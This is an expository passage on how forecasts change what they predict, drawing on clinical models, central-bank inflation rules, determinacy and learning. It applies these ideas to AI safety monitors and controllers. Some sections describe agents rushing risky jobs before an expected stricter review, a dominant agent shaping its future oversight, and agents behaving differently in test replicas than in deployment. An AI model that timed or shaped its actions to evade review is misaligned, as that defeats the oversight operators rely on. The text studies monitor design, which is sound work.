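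Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 70 percent of them survive six months with or without treatment. Of the patients with fast-growing tumours, 40 percent survive with treatment and 20 percent without it. When the hospital treated everyone, the model's accuracy, measured by AUC, was about 0.65. Under the new policy, patients with fast-growing tumours go untreated, so the two groups' survival rates differ more. The AUC rises to about 0.75, while overall survival falls from 55 to 45 percent.

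Van Amsterdam and colleagues' general result is about a model that sorts patients into two groups. It assumes that doctors used to treat everybody or nobody, that they now treat only one group, and that the mix of patients stays the same. If the treatment benefits both groups and doctors give it to the patients with the better forecast, the AUC can't fall after deployment, whatever the model's accuracy beforehand. But if doctors used to treat everybody, the group that loses the treatment is worse off. In simulations with ordinary treatment effects, harmful policies sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1.

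If doctors used to treat nobody and now treat the patients at high risk of a heart attack, a fall in AUC means that the treatment is helping, and a rise means that it is doing harm. Similarly, the monitor in the example above began blocking runs that had previously gone ahead, and its apparent AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.43 because the blocking worked.

Calibration is another common measure. A model is calibrated if, among the patients to whom it gives a 40 percent chance of survival, 40 percent survive. The hospital's model would fail this test after deployment, because only 20 percent of the patients with fast-growing tumours would now survive. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if it changed nobody's treatment, or changed it only where treatment makes no difference, so a model that passes both times was no use for deciding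 whom to treat. A self-consistent forecast can still be useful, like the 0.23 in the earlier reviewing example, which would be wrong if the reviewers stopped work.

Retraining on new data can make a harmful forecast worse. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that refuses an artificial lung to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10 percent. The model predicts a 9 percent chance for transplant patients with severe lung failure, so the hospital refuses them the machine, and they die. After retraining, the model predicts that their chance is zero. Van Amsterdam and colleagues add that the monitoring recommended by American and European medical regulators focuses mostly on predictive performance, which would not protect patients against this.

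### Honest forecasts that look biased

Economists often test a forecaster by plotting outcomes against forecasts and fitting a straight line. If the forecasts are right on average at every level, the line has a slope of 1 and passes through the origin. The usual explanation for any other line is that the forecaster is irrational, or minds errors in one direction more than in the other. *Forecasting with Feedback* (Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu, 2024) shows that a rational forecaster who only wants to minimise the average squared error can also fail the test, if the forecast influences policy and the forecaster isn't sure how strongly.

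Suppose inflation is heading for 5 percent and the central bank's target is 2 percent. If the forecast is F percent, the bank's response lowers inflation by x(F − 2) percentage points. The forecaster knows only that x is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. A forecast of 3.5 percent would be right on average, since inflation would turn out to be either 4.25 or 2.75 percent. But a slightly lower forecast has a smaller expected squared error, because the bank responds less to a forecast closer to its target, which makes inflation less uncertain. The best forecast by this measure is about 3.41 percent, even though inflation then averages about 3.59 percent.

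If inflation were heading as far below the target as it is above it here, the best forecast would be too high by the same amount. The forecaster leans towards the target, so the direction of the bias depends on the state of the economy. If the forecaster knew x exactly, or if the bank ignored the forecast, the best forecast would be right on average.

In this example, the bank reads the forecast as if it described inflation without any response. If the bank instead understands how the forecaster shades the numbers, the fitted line can slope downward. When x has an average of 0.98 and a variance of 0.1, the slope is 1.05 for the bank that reads the forecast naively and −0.22 for the bank that understands the shading. If a bank that understands the shading responds, on average, by exactly enough to close the gap, inflation averages 2 percent whatever the forecast, and the slope is zero. This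 is Woodford's result with a forecast in place of the indicator.

Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu compare the model with the inflation forecasts the Fed's staff prepare for its policy meetings. The bias in these forecasts has changed sign several times since the 1970s. The slope was close to 1 from the mid-1980s to the early 1990s and again at the end of the 1990s, then fell well below zero in the mid-2000s and later stayed near zero. Other economists had attributed such changes to lapses in rationality or to shifts in which errors the Fed most wanted to avoid. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu suggest feedback as one of several possible causes. The comparison is loose because the staff start from an assumed path for interest rates and don't simply predict what the committee will do.

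Tests of this kind remain standard. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (Coroneo, 2025) describes central-bank forecasts as tools for managing inflation, not ends in themselves, but still recommends regressing outcomes on forecasts to detect departures from rationality. The model applies most directly to an AI monitor that forecasts an amount, such as how many records an agent will corrupt, and is unsure how human reviewers will respond. Forecasts that were consistently too low for dangerous agents wouldn't by themselves show that the monitor had misjudged those agents.

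### Measuring what an intervention changes

To value a monitor, an operator needs to know how blocking changes outcomes. In the constructed log, the monitor prevented 95 harms and stopped 45 harmless runs, but the log contains neither number. The monitor was worth having if the benefit of preventing one harm was more than about half the loss from one needless stop.

The most direct way to estimate how many flags were justified is to withhold the intervention at random. If the operator let 14 of the 140 flagged runs go ahead, about 9 or 10 would cause harm, which would put the estimated share of justified flags near the true figure of 68 percent, with a standard error of about 12 points. Halving that error would take 56 runs and cause about 38 harms. Far fewer runs are needed to rule out the safe agent that could have produced the same log. With the dangerous agent, three randomly chosen flagged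 runs would have only about a 3 percent chance of all being harmless, though the test would cause about two harms on average. An operator could accept this if the harm were a badly formatted report, but hardly if it were the loss of a hospital's records.

Hospitals have a similar difficulty when they decide by a fixed rule who gets extra care, because no comparable patients go without it. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, point out that a hospital could suspend the care for everyone for a while, but might then have to send home the team that provides it. A randomised trial keeps the team at work. The usual way to evaluate a prediction model in such a trial is to use only the patients who didn't get the care, which wastes the rest of the data. Chen and colleagues also use the treated patients, reweighted to resemble patients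 who would or would not have been readmitted without the care. In a trial of phone calls to discharged patients, their method needed about 200 patients to compare two readmission models with reasonable confidence, while the usual method needed more than 1,000. This reduction depends on good estimates of each patient's risk and of how much the calls help.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend measuring the effect of the whole system, including how doctors respond, by randomising which caregivers have access to the model and comparing their patients. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that such trials are expensive and sometimes unethical, and can take so long that the model is out of date by the end.

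Random checks also help when a forecast lets something through. Some companies let automatic tests decide which changes to an AI product can skip a live trial. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) points out that the company then stops collecting outcomes for the changes the tests approve, so it can't notice if the tests stop predicting real results. The paper suggests sending a random fraction of the approved changes to a live trial anyway.

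When an action depends on a fixed threshold, an operator can estimate its effect by comparing cases just above and just below the threshold. If a monitor blocks runs with risk scores above 0.3, runs scoring 0.29 and 0.31 should be nearly alike except for the block. The operator doesn't have to deliberately withhold the block from any runs, but the comparison measures the benefit of blocking only near the threshold, so it reveals little about the most dangerous runs. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) finds a further complication when a hospital keeps updating its model or threshold, because the outcomes of earlier patients then affect how doctors treat later ones.

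A causal model avoids experimenting on live cases by estimating what would happen under each possible action, including the one not taken, rather than predicting what will happen under current practice. This is close to what Woodford wanted from central banks, but the estimates are hard to score and depend on assumptions. For medical records, the main assumption is that the data include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. If a monitor has always blocked its most suspicious runs, there are no examples of what happens when such runs continue, so the model has to extrapolate. Woodford acknowledged that nobody can be certain of having the right model, and saw merit in testing a policy under several rival models to find out which of their disagreements matter.

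The remaining option is to test where mistakes have no consequences. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends that clinicians review samples of both what an AI judge rejected and what it accepted. This is safe because clinicians can read a rejected answer without it being sent to a patient. It works when an expert can recognise the harm by reading the answer, but when an agent acts over many steps, someone has to run the rejected actions to see whether they cause harm.

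Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, ran agents on the same tasks with and without a critic, a small language model that predicted when an agent was about to fail. The critic's AUC was 0.94. When it raised an alarm, the system either undid the agent's last step or added a warning. On a question-answering benchmark, this cut one agent's success rate from 64 percent to below 39 percent. The result depends on how many failing runs the intervention rescues and how many successful ones it derails. If p is the share of runs that fail without the critic, r the share of those that it rescues, and d the share of the successful runs that it derails, success changes by

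pr − (1 − p)d.

In a 50-task pilot on simulated household chores, p was about 89 percent, r about 12 percent and d about 56 percent, which implies a gain of about 4.5 points. On the full set of 202 tasks, that agent's best gain was 2.8 points. Vasudev and colleagues recommend running such a pilot before any deployment. It takes little work, but its estimate of d is rough when so few runs succeed in the first place.

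A more precise method is to return an agent to the same moment several times and try a different action each time. *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) did this with agents that were doing similar chores and could continue, hand over to an expert or quit. Among the moments with a predicted risk of failure above 0.7, handing over was best in 46 percent and quitting in 48 percent, so the system couldn't choose the best action from the risk score alone. Training the same kind of predictor on the value of handing over, instead of the risk of failure, cut the average loss compared with the best choice from 0.51 to 0.09. A separate test used 300 new tasks and a stronger model to take over. With a controller trained on the outcomes of the different actions, 45 percent of tasks succeeded, compared with 37 percent for a controller that relied on failure risk, and there were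 fewer handovers.

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested robot failure monitors by replaying simulated robot arms from more than 10,000 saved moments. Existing monitors passed 61 of 75 checks of how well and how early they detected failure. None passed any of the 15 checks of whether stopping and restarting the robot on their alarms cost less than never intervening. The robots in the main tests failed only 11 to 14 percent of the time, so even a monitor that caught every failure would reduce costs only if it interrupted no more than about 3 percent of successful runs. Where failures were more common, one monitor did sometimes reduce costs. All these figures depend on assumed costs, and every failure was a robot running out of time, which is far milder than the harms safety monitors are meant to prevent.

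Replaying an agent requires a copy of its surroundings that can be reset, which is easy to make for a household simulation but hard for a live company network. The agent might also behave differently if it could tell the copy from the real thing. An operator could randomly allow some actions the monitor would have blocked when the damage is easy to undo, and use replays for the rest. But the estimate of how well the monitor prevents the worst harms would then depend entirely on how realistic the replays were.

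## When a forecast-based rule leaves the outcome undetermined

Most of the monitors so far made one decision at a time, so a single reaction map described the whole problem. A central bank resets its interest rate repeatedly, and firms and households act partly on what they expect it to do later. Even if they all forecast correctly, the bank's rule may allow many outcomes. Economists call a rule determinate if it is consistent with only one bounded path of inflation (one that doesn't grow without limit), and indeterminate if it is consistent with many. A two-equation model is enough to show why Bernanke and Woodford found forecast-based rules so prone to indeterminacy.

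### A rule that fixes only the expectation

The model comes from Cochrane (2011), in *Determinacy and Identification with Taylor Rules*. Let π be inflation and i the interest rate, both measured from their normal levels. A prime marks next quarter's value, and E marks what people expect on average, given what they know now. Savers always require the same return after inflation, so the interest rate moves one for one with expected inflation:

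i = Eπ′.

The second equation is the bank's rule. If the bank responds to current inflation with strength φ, it sets i = φπ, and the two equations together give

Eπ′ = φπ.

If φ is 1.5 and inflation is 1 point above target, people must expect it to be 1.5 points above target next quarter, 2.25 the quarter after, and about 58 after ten quarters. The only bounded path has inflation on target throughout, so the rule is determinate. If φ is 0.5, any gap halves every quarter, so every starting point gives a bounded path and the rule is indeterminate.

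Now suppose the bank responds to the forecast instead and sets i = φEπ′. The two equations give Eπ′ = φEπ′, so unless φ = 1, expected inflation must always be zero, which is the target. But the equations no longer contain current inflation, so actual inflation can miss the target by any surprise that averages zero.

For example, firms might all watch a televised coin toss and raise their prices by 3 percent more than usual after heads and 3 percent less after tails. Everyone's forecast is right on average, and the forecast for the following quarter is always zero, so the bank never moves its interest rate. Economists call the coin toss a sunspot, a random event that affects the economy only because people expect it to. Making φ larger does not prevent this, because the rule fixes only the expectation.

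### Reacting too weakly or too strongly

In the two-equation model, the bank cannot influence demand. The standard model for studying monetary policy adds prices that firms can change only now and then, and the output gap x, the percentage by which output exceeds its normal level:

x = Ex′ − σ(i − Eπ′)

π = βEπ′ + κx.

In the first equation, people spend less now if the real interest rate (the interest rate minus expected inflation) is high, and more if they expect good times next quarter. The number σ measures how strongly they respond to the real rate. In the second equation, firms set prices based on the inflation they expect and on current demand. The weight they put on next quarter is β, which is slightly below 1, and κ measures how strongly demand affects prices.

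Suppose the bank again sets i = φEπ′. One way to test for indeterminacy is to look for a path on which inflation and the output gap are both multiplied by the same number, λ, every quarter. If some λ between −1 and 1 satisfies the equations, inflation could start anywhere and return to target, with everyone's expectations correct along the way. Replacing Ex′ with λx and Eπ′ with λπ gives

(1 − λ)x = −σ(φ − 1)λπ

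(1 − βλ)π = κx,

and eliminating x and π leaves

(1 − λ)(1 − βλ) = −κσ(φ − 1)λ.

This is a quadratic equation in λ, and its two solutions multiply to 1/β, which is greater than 1. At most one of them can therefore lie between −1 and 1, and as φ changes, it can enter that range only through 1 or −1. Setting λ = 1 gives φ = 1. Setting λ = −1 gives 2(1 + β) = κσ(φ − 1). Between these two values of φ, every path except the one on target grows without limit, so the rule is determinate only if

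1 < φ < 1 + 2(1 + β)/(κσ).

With β = 0.99, κ = 0.3 and σ = 1, values that Cochrane takes from earlier work on US policy, the upper limit is about 14.3.

The lower limit is the Taylor principle that a central bank should raise its interest rate by more than any rise in inflation. If φ is 0.9, λ is about 0.845. Suppose people come to believe, for no good reason, that inflation is 1 point above target and will fade at that rate. They expect it to be 0.845 points above target next quarter, so the bank raises its interest rate by 0.76 points and the real rate falls by about 0.08 points. The real rate stays low for many quarters, which lifts output about half a percent above normal. That extra demand and the expected inflation together push inflation to exactly 1 point above target, so the belief comes true.

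Above the upper limit, the bank reacts so strongly that expected inflation can alternate between above and below target. If φ is 16, λ is about −0.5. People might expect inflation half a point below target next quarter. The bank responds by cutting its interest rate by about 8 points, and the resulting boom puts inflation 1 point above target now. Next quarter, people expect inflation to rise above target again, so the bank raises rates sharply and inflation falls half a point below target, as forecast. The swings halve each quarter and could have started at any size.

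In this model, there is no upper limit on how strongly a bank can respond to current inflation. Such a bank raises rates when the boom creates inflation, whereas a bank that looks only at next quarter's forecast cuts them.

### Looking further ahead

An upper limit of 14.3 would hardly constrain a real central bank, but central banks usually use forecasts more than one quarter ahead. Levine, McAdam and Pearlman (2007), in *Inflation-Forecast-Based Rules and Indeterminacy*, calculated the limit for longer horizons, using a similar model with values estimated from US data. In their example, the bank changes its rate gradually, with 80 percent of last quarter's rate carrying over into this quarter's. The coefficient in the table is the bank's eventual response to a lasting rise in the forecast, and it must also always exceed 1.

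| Quarters ahead | Largest coefficient that gives a unique path |
|---|---|
| 1 | 102 |
| 2 | 12.0 |
| 3 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 1.70 |
| 5 | 1.00 |
| 6 | none |

With a forecast horizon of five quarters, the upper limit on the coefficient nearly equals the lower one, and at six quarters no coefficient works. Levine and colleagues explain that a change in inflation today has mostly faded by the date of a distant forecast. If 70 percent of it survived each quarter, only about 12 percent would be left after six quarters. A bank that reacts to the distant forecast therefore barely reacts to current inflation, much as if its coefficient were below 1. A larger coefficient doesn't fix this, because at longer horizons overreaction begins at smaller coefficients.

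A bank that changes its interest rate more gradually can use a longer forecast horizon. By their formula, the longest workable horizon is close to 1/(1 − ρ) quarters, where ρ is the share of last quarter's rate that carries over. With no carry-over, a bank could respond to forecasts only about one quarter ahead. To respond to a forecast eight quarters ahead, the horizon that the Bank of England often cited, it would need a ρ of at least about 0.875.

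To explain why central banks nevertheless describe themselves as forward-looking, Levine and colleagues suggest that banks in effect respond to a weighted sum of current and all future inflation, with smaller weights on later quarters. In their model, such a rule gives a unique path for any coefficient above 1, as long as ρ exceeds the factor by which the weights shrink each quarter. Compared with the ideal policy, the best rule aimed at a single forecast four quarters ahead did as much damage as a permanent output gap of about 2 percent, while a weighted rule with an average horizon of 11 quarters did as much damage as a gap of 0.13 percent.

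The result is even stronger if the bank uses the weighted sum to decide how much to change its interest rate, instead of what level to set. Any positive response then gives a unique path. Suppose people expected a burst of inflation that would then fade. The bank would raise its rate in every quarter of the burst and have no reason to lower it afterwards. The rate would stay too high for the economy to return to normal, so the expectation can't come true.

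### Why a bank should respond to the past

A rule for changes in the interest rate makes today's policy depend on past policy. Svensson and Woodford (2004), in *Implementing Optimal Policy through Inflation-Forecast Targeting*, argue that a purely forward-looking bank, whose decisions are affected only by things that matter for the forecast, is missing some dependence of this kind.

One example is an economy in which past inflation and output have no effect on the future. The central bank knows everything the public knows about outside disturbances, such as changes in productivity, but must set its interest rate before it sees the public's current decisions and expectations. Its forecast, and therefore its interest rate, depends only on the disturbances. If people begin to expect higher inflation for reasons unrelated to these disturbances, the bank does not raise the rate in response, so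 the outcome is indeterminate.

This also casts doubt on the safe range between 1 and 14.3. The derivation assumed that the interest rate always equals φ times what people expect, even when their expectations shift. Svensson and Woodford point out that a real bank has to forecast those expectations, and that a forecast built only from outside disturbances leaves the outcome undetermined even if φ is within the range. A bank that relies only on its own model avoids the distortions in other people's forecasts, as earlier sections showed, but it can miss a change in expectations that its model does not predict.

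One proposed remedy is to modify the bank's objective so that it penalises outcomes differently depending on what happened before. Another is to commit the bank to a condition that its forecasts must satisfy, and to include past conditions in it. Either can also improve the economy's response to ordinary shocks. People set prices partly by what they expect the bank to do later, so the bank can help by promising a particular response to today's shock. But a bank that decides afresh every time has no reason to keep that promise.

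The Federal Reserve tried a one-sided version of this in its 2020 strategy. After inflation had been below target, it would aim above target for a while. Cochrane (2025), in *The Next Strategy Reviews*, remarks that the Fed seemed unwilling to do the reverse after inflation rose to 8 percent. He also asks whether the Fed should stop using forecasts to announce a future path for its interest rate and instead say how it will react to events, since every inflation forecast, including the Fed's own, had failed so badly.

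### US policy before and after 1979

Inflation in the United States was high and unstable in the 1970s, and it fell after Paul Volcker became chairman of the Fed in 1979. In *Monetary Policy Rules and Macroeconomic Stability*, Clarida, Gali and Gertler (1998) estimated how the Fed set interest rates before and after his appointment, and found that it responded much more strongly to expected inflation afterwards. In their model, the earlier rule allowed lasting, self-fulfilling swings in inflation and output, while the later rule was stabilising.

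Cochrane reports that their main estimate of the later coefficient was 2.15. He repeated the exercise with data up to 2010 and obtained 0.85 for 1960–79 (standard error 0.13) and 3.66 for 1984–2010 (standard error 1.69). Given its standard error, the early coefficient is not far enough below 1 to settle the question on its own.

Lubik and Schorfheide (2003), in *Testing for Indeterminacy*, estimated a whole model of the economy, because indeterminacy depends on more than the central bank's rule. They gave determinacy a prior probability of 53 percent. After they took account of the data, the probability of indeterminacy was nearly 100 percent for 1960–79, and the probability of determinacy was about 98 percent for late 1982 to 1997. They estimated the Fed's response to inflation at 0.8 to 0.9 in the first period and 2.2 in the second. Results were inconclusive for a sample that included the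 first three years after Volcker's appointment.

Even if policy left the outcome undetermined in the 1970s, sunspots may not have caused the inflation. Indeterminacy can also change how the economy responds to ordinary shocks, and the data slightly favour a version of the model in which that is its only effect. In one set of estimates, a surprise increase in the interest rate lowers inflation by half a point at first, but inflation then rises to about 0.2 points above normal.

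Lubik and Schorfheide also warn that, under their method, a missing piece of the model can look like indeterminacy. Inflation in their model tends to be more persistent under indeterminacy, so an ordinary source of persistence left out of the model could produce the same pattern. When they tried a model with more sources of persistence, restricted to determinacy, the data still favoured their original explanation. But Castelnuovo and Fanelli (2011) note that economists using different models have reached different conclusions about the same period.

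*Monetary Policy Rules, Macroeconomic Stability and Inflation* (Orphanides, 2001) presents the most direct challenge. Earlier studies had used revised statistics, which Fed officials didn't have when they made their decisions. Using the information available at the time, Orphanides found that the Fed had responded strongly to inflation forecasts both before and after 1979. In later work, which Lubik and Schorfheide cite, he suggested that the Fed kept policy too loose because it had overestimated how much the economy could produce. On that account, the Fed's mistake was in this estimate rather than in how strongly it responded to forecasts.

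An economy with an indeterminate rule may also be easier to forecast. In *Indeterminacy and Forecastability*, Fujiwara and Hirose (2011) took the model Lubik and Schorfheide had estimated and used it to forecast US inflation a year ahead for 1960–79. The typical error was 2.81 percentage points with a coefficient of 0.95, which makes the rule indeterminate, and 3.45 with a coefficient of 1.05, which makes it determinate. The indeterminate version did better because its inflation was more persistent, so past inflation was more informative. It lost this advantage when they assumed much larger sunspot shocks, which raised its error to 4.07. A good forecasting record is therefore not evidence that a rule is determinate.

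The Fed may have broken the Taylor principle again in 2021. In the same 2025 volume, Orphanides argues that it did so by holding its interest rate near zero while expected inflation rose. The one-year real interest rate fell below −4 percent. Cochrane observes that inflation later eased without a large recession and without interest rates rising far above inflation. The episode is hard to use as a test because an indeterminate rule allows self-fulfilling inflation without causing it.

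### Cochrane's objection

In public, central bankers usually explain the Taylor principle by saying that higher interest rates reduce demand and so bring inflation back down. Cochrane doesn't dispute the algebra of determinacy but argues that it relies on a different mechanism. In the two-equation model with φ at 1.5, the bank's response to inflation makes future inflation higher. The path that keeps inflation on target is unique only because economists discard all the paths that explode.

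Cochrane sees no economic reason to discard the explosive paths. Limited resources can rule out an explosion in real quantities such as output, but prices can rise indefinitely, and hyperinflations have happened. He also notes that a φ below −1 would work as well as one above 1. If a bank cut its rate sharply whenever inflation rose, the only bounded path would again be the one on target, although the cuts would not cool the economy. On every other path, inflation would swing ever more widely between high and low.

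Other economists have tried to exclude the exploding paths by adding a promise, such as a government commitment to return to a gold standard if inflation gets out of hand. Cochrane replies that such a promise could end an inflation without preventing it. If people can keep trading at every date, a path on which inflation soars until the government stops it is still possible. To exclude that path, the government would have to promise a policy under which markets could not function, and he doubts that anyone believes it would do so. On his reading, one well-known proposal has the central bank demand a high interest rate and a low one at the same time, for a single period.

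Cochrane's objection also undermines the evidence from regressions. If the theory is right, inflation always jumps to the one value from which it doesn't explode, so nobody sees how the bank would have responded to an explosion. He generated artificial data from a sticky-price model in which the true coefficient was 2, and the usual regression gave 1.44. In another example the true coefficient was always 1.1, but the estimate rose from 0.9 to 3.1 when the bank became better at offsetting changes in demand. That rise would look just like the change others have found in the United States, though Cochrane doesn't claim that this is what happened there. As with Woodford's indicators, the regression measures a mixture of the economy's shocks and the bank's response to them.

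If Cochrane is right about the explosive paths, a coefficient above 1 doesn't determine inflation either. His preferred explanation is that government finances determine it, through the taxes and spending that people expect to back the public debt. His argument implies that any other system with a determinate rule also needs a reason to exclude the explosive paths, and sometimes there is a good one.

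### Agents that rush before a review tightens

None of these economists discusses AI. Their results depend on households and firms acting on their expectations, and the AI equivalent would be agents that act now on how strict they expect a controller to be later. Most monitors don't deal with such agents, but the following example is constructed to include them.

A company runs a large number of AI agents for its customers. Some of their jobs are risky, such as changing a live database, and an agent can do such a job today or leave it for another day. Every morning, a controller decides how strictly to review that day's risky jobs. Let r be the number of risky jobs and s the strictness of review, both measured from their normal levels. Agents do more risky jobs today if they expect the review to be stricter tomorrow:

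r = ⅔(Es′ − s).

The company wants the controller to tighten before trouble arrives, so strictness depends on a forecast of tomorrow's risky jobs:

s = φEr′.

If φ is 2, the following pattern satisfies both equations on every day.

| Day | Risky jobs, compared with normal | Strictness, compared with normal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +40 | −40 |
| 2 | −20 | +20 |
| 3 | +10 | −10 |
| 4 | −5 | +5 |

On day 1, the controller correctly forecasts that day 2 will be quiet, so it reviews lightly. The agents correctly expect a strict review on day 2, so they do 40 extra risky jobs on day 1. Only their expectation caused the rush, and 80 extra jobs on day 1, or none, would be just as consistent with correct forecasts. A rumour about the controller could act as a sunspot if the agents all took it as a sign to hurry.

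The same search for λ gives 1 = ⅔φ(λ² − λ), which has λ = −1 as a solution when φ = 0.75. If φ, the strength of the controller's response to its forecast, is below 0.75, the only bounded path is the normal one. A company that made the controller more sensitive as a safety measure could push φ above 0.75.

The company could instead have the controller respond to today's risky jobs, so that s = φr. With φ still 2, the equations give Er′ = 1.75r, so a rush of 40 jobs today makes sense only if the agents expect 70 tomorrow and more than 120 the day after. Customers supply a limited number of jobs, so the rushes can't keep growing, and agents that know this have no reason to start one. This physical limit rules out the explosive paths without any threat, so Cochrane's objection doesn't apply here as it does to prices.

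Responding only to today's jobs may be too slow if one of them could cause permanent damage. The controller could respond to today's jobs with strength φ₀ and to the forecast with strength φ₁. Applying the same method shows that the normal path is then unique if φ₁ is less than φ₀ + 0.75. A controller that responds to the forecast with strength 2 would therefore need to respond to today's jobs with strength greater than 1.25.

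The comparison with monetary policy fails if what happens tomorrow doesn't matter to the agents. Many agents finish one task and keep no memory of it, so they have no later job they could do early. If they react only to today's review, there can still be several self-consistent sequences of forecasts when the controller responds strongly to forecasts. But the controller's forecasts are then the only expectations involved, so its designer can decide which sequence it uses.

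It also fails if there is only one agent or a few large ones. Each household in the economic models is too small to affect the interest rate, and Cochrane notes that a threat that is useless against such households could change an opponent's behaviour in a game. An agent that does most of the risky jobs could influence tomorrow's review by what it does today, and would have a reason to plan accordingly. Thousands of copies of one model are more like the households, though they might follow the same rumour more readily because they reason alike.

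In theory, a known end date removes the indeterminacy. If everyone is certain that risky jobs and reviews will be exactly normal from some date on, the equations imply that they are also normal the day before, and so on every earlier day. In practice, this protection is weak when φ is 2. In the pattern above, the departure from normal halves every day, so the 40 extra jobs on day 1 require agents to expect a departure of only about 0.04 jobs ten days later. Hardly anyone could be certain enough about that day to rule out such a small departure.

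The agents also have to know how the controller would respond to rushes that never occur, and to forecast each other correctly from the first day. A company could help agents know the controller's response by publishing its rule. Correct forecasts from the first day are a strong assumption even for households, and agents that started with wrong forecasts might not learn to follow any of these paths.

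## Whether repeated forecasting settles down

The agents and the controller in the last example had to forecast each other correctly from the first day. More often, forecasters start with a wrong number, see what happens and correct it. Whether they reach a self-consistent forecast depends on how strongly the outcome reacts to the forecast and how much they change the forecast with each correction.

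### Correcting a single number

Suppose a monitor announces each month what percentage of an agent's runs will cause harm. Reviewers check the runs more closely when the forecast is higher, and the monitor's next forecast is the harm rate it has just observed. Let the reaction map be a straight line:

f(p) = a + bp.

The self-consistent forecast is p* = a/(1 − b), and the gap between the forecast and p* is multiplied by b each month. The forecasts therefore converge to p* from any starting point if b is between −1 and 1.

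When the forecast rises by 1 percentage point, one team of reviewers makes extra checks that cut the harm rate by 0.8 points (b = −0.8), and a second team's extra checks cut it by 1.25 points (b = −1.25). If a is 54 for the first team and 67.5 for the second, the self-consistent forecast is 30 percent for both. The table shows the forecasts, in percent, when the monitor starts at 40.

| Month | b = −0.8 | b = −1.25 | b = −1.25, moving halfway |
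|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 2 | 22.0 | 17.5 | 28.8 |
| 3 | 36.4 | 45.6 | 30.2 |
| 4 | 24.9 | 10.5 | 30.0 |
| 5 | 34.1 | 54.4 | 30.0 |
| 6 | 26.7 | 0.0 | 30.0 |
| 7 | 32.6 | 67.5 | 30.0 |

The swings shrink with the first team but grow with the second until the harm rate reaches zero. The forecast for the second team then alternates between 0 and 67.5 percent. This team responds more effectively to each warning, but it relaxes when the forecast is zero, and about two-thirds of the next month's runs cause harm.

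In the last column, the monitor damps its updates by moving only halfway from its old forecast to the observed rate. If it moves a fraction g of the way, the multiplier becomes 1 − g(1 − b), so moving halfway changes it from −1.25 to −0.125. A small enough step makes the forecasts converge for any b below 1, but no step does if b is above 1. With b = 1.25, moving halfway gives a multiplier of 1.125, which only slows the drift away from p*. The startup founder's forecast of 0.8 was unstable in this way.

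A forecaster who knew b could forecast p* immediately. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt 2026) shows that two consecutive updates are enough to calculate b if the reaction is linear. The second team's first update lowers the forecast by 22.5 points and the next raises it by 28.1, so b is −28.1/22.5, or −1.25. This works even though the forecasts are diverging. Because real harm rates also vary by chance, the estimate of b would have a standard error of about 0.09 with 1,000 runs a month. If the monitor had started at 32 percent, the corrections would be smaller, which would raise the standard error to about 0.46.

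### Expectational stability

A forecaster could also announce the average of its first guess and every outcome since. Its forecast then moves halfway to the first outcome, a third of the way to the second, a quarter of the way to the third, and so on. With the second team of reviewers, its forecasts would be 40, 28.8 and 29.7 percent, and would then rise slowly toward 30.

Because these steps keep shrinking, overshooting eventually stops being a problem, and the forecasts converge as long as b is below 1. Economists call this condition expectational stability, or E-stability. They let a belief change at a rate equal to the gap between the outcome it produces and the belief, and ask whether the gap closes. Averaging can be very slow, however. If b is 0.9, a forecaster that always jumps to the latest outcome halves its error in about seven rounds. For one that averages, the error halves only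 each time the total number of rounds grows about a thousandfold.

Evans and Honkapohja (2005), in *Monetary Policy, Expectations and Commitment*, apply this test to central banks. In their model, people don't know how the economy works and re-estimate their forecasting rules as new data arrive. As in the previous section's economy, firms change prices only occasionally, but the model adds shocks to demand and prices. Evans and Honkapohja first derive the best policy for a bank that can commit in advance, then compare ways of turning it into an interest-rate rule.

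One rule makes the interest rate depend only on the shocks and last quarter's output gap. The bank calculates the right rate by assuming that people already have correct expectations. Evans and Honkapohja prove that this rule is unstable under learning for all parameter values. Suppose people expect inflation to be 1 point too high. The shocks haven't changed, so the bank leaves the interest rate unchanged. With the values used in the previous section, firms' pricing adds 0.99 points to inflation, and the fall in the real interest rate adds another 0.3 by raising demand. Inflation is therefore 1.29 points too high, and people conclude that they expected too little. Three sets of parameter values from earlier studies imply b values of 1.04, 1.14 and 1.29. In one simulation, inflation became explosive after about 110 periods.

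The other rule responds directly to what people expect, as well as to the shocks and past output. If the bank gives the output gap a quarter of the weight it gives inflation, it raises its rate by about 1.87 points for each extra point of expected inflation. This lowers b from 1.29 to 0.73. Under this kind of rule, people learn the correct expectations for all parameter values, and the outcome is determinate.

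This bank observes the shocks itself and watches private expectations so that it can offset people's mistakes. Bernanke and Woodford's warning against steering by private forecasts concerned a bank that used them to find out about shocks. This bank needs good measurements of expectations, which may not exist. It also needs to know how the economy responds, although Evans and Honkapohja found in related work that estimates could be enough.

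The instability result depends partly on what people know when they forecast. If they can use the current quarter's inflation and output, the first rule is stable for some parameter values, and the second is stable for all of them. Determinacy, meaning that a rule allows only one path, is a separate test from learning. The first rule can be determinate even when people can't learn that path, and another rule in the paper has settings under which people can learn one path but others are also possible.

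### When retraining converges

Machine-learning developers usually revise a whole model instead of a single number. They deploy a model, collect the resulting data, train a new model on it and repeat. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in the paper that named performative prediction, proved conditions under which this process settles down. Their theorem covers models defined by a list of numbers, called parameters, and trained to minimise a loss, a penalty for wrong predictions. The theorem uses three quantities.

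- **Sensitivity, ε**, limits how much the data react. If two models' parameters differ by 1 unit, the data they produce differ by at most ε. The measure is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance by which examples would have to move to turn one set of data into the other.
- **Strong convexity, γ**, is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards as the parameters change. A larger γ means a steeper-sided valley around the best parameters.
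- **Smoothness, β**, limits how fast the slope of the loss changes. If the parameters or an example change by 1 unit, the slope changes by at most β.

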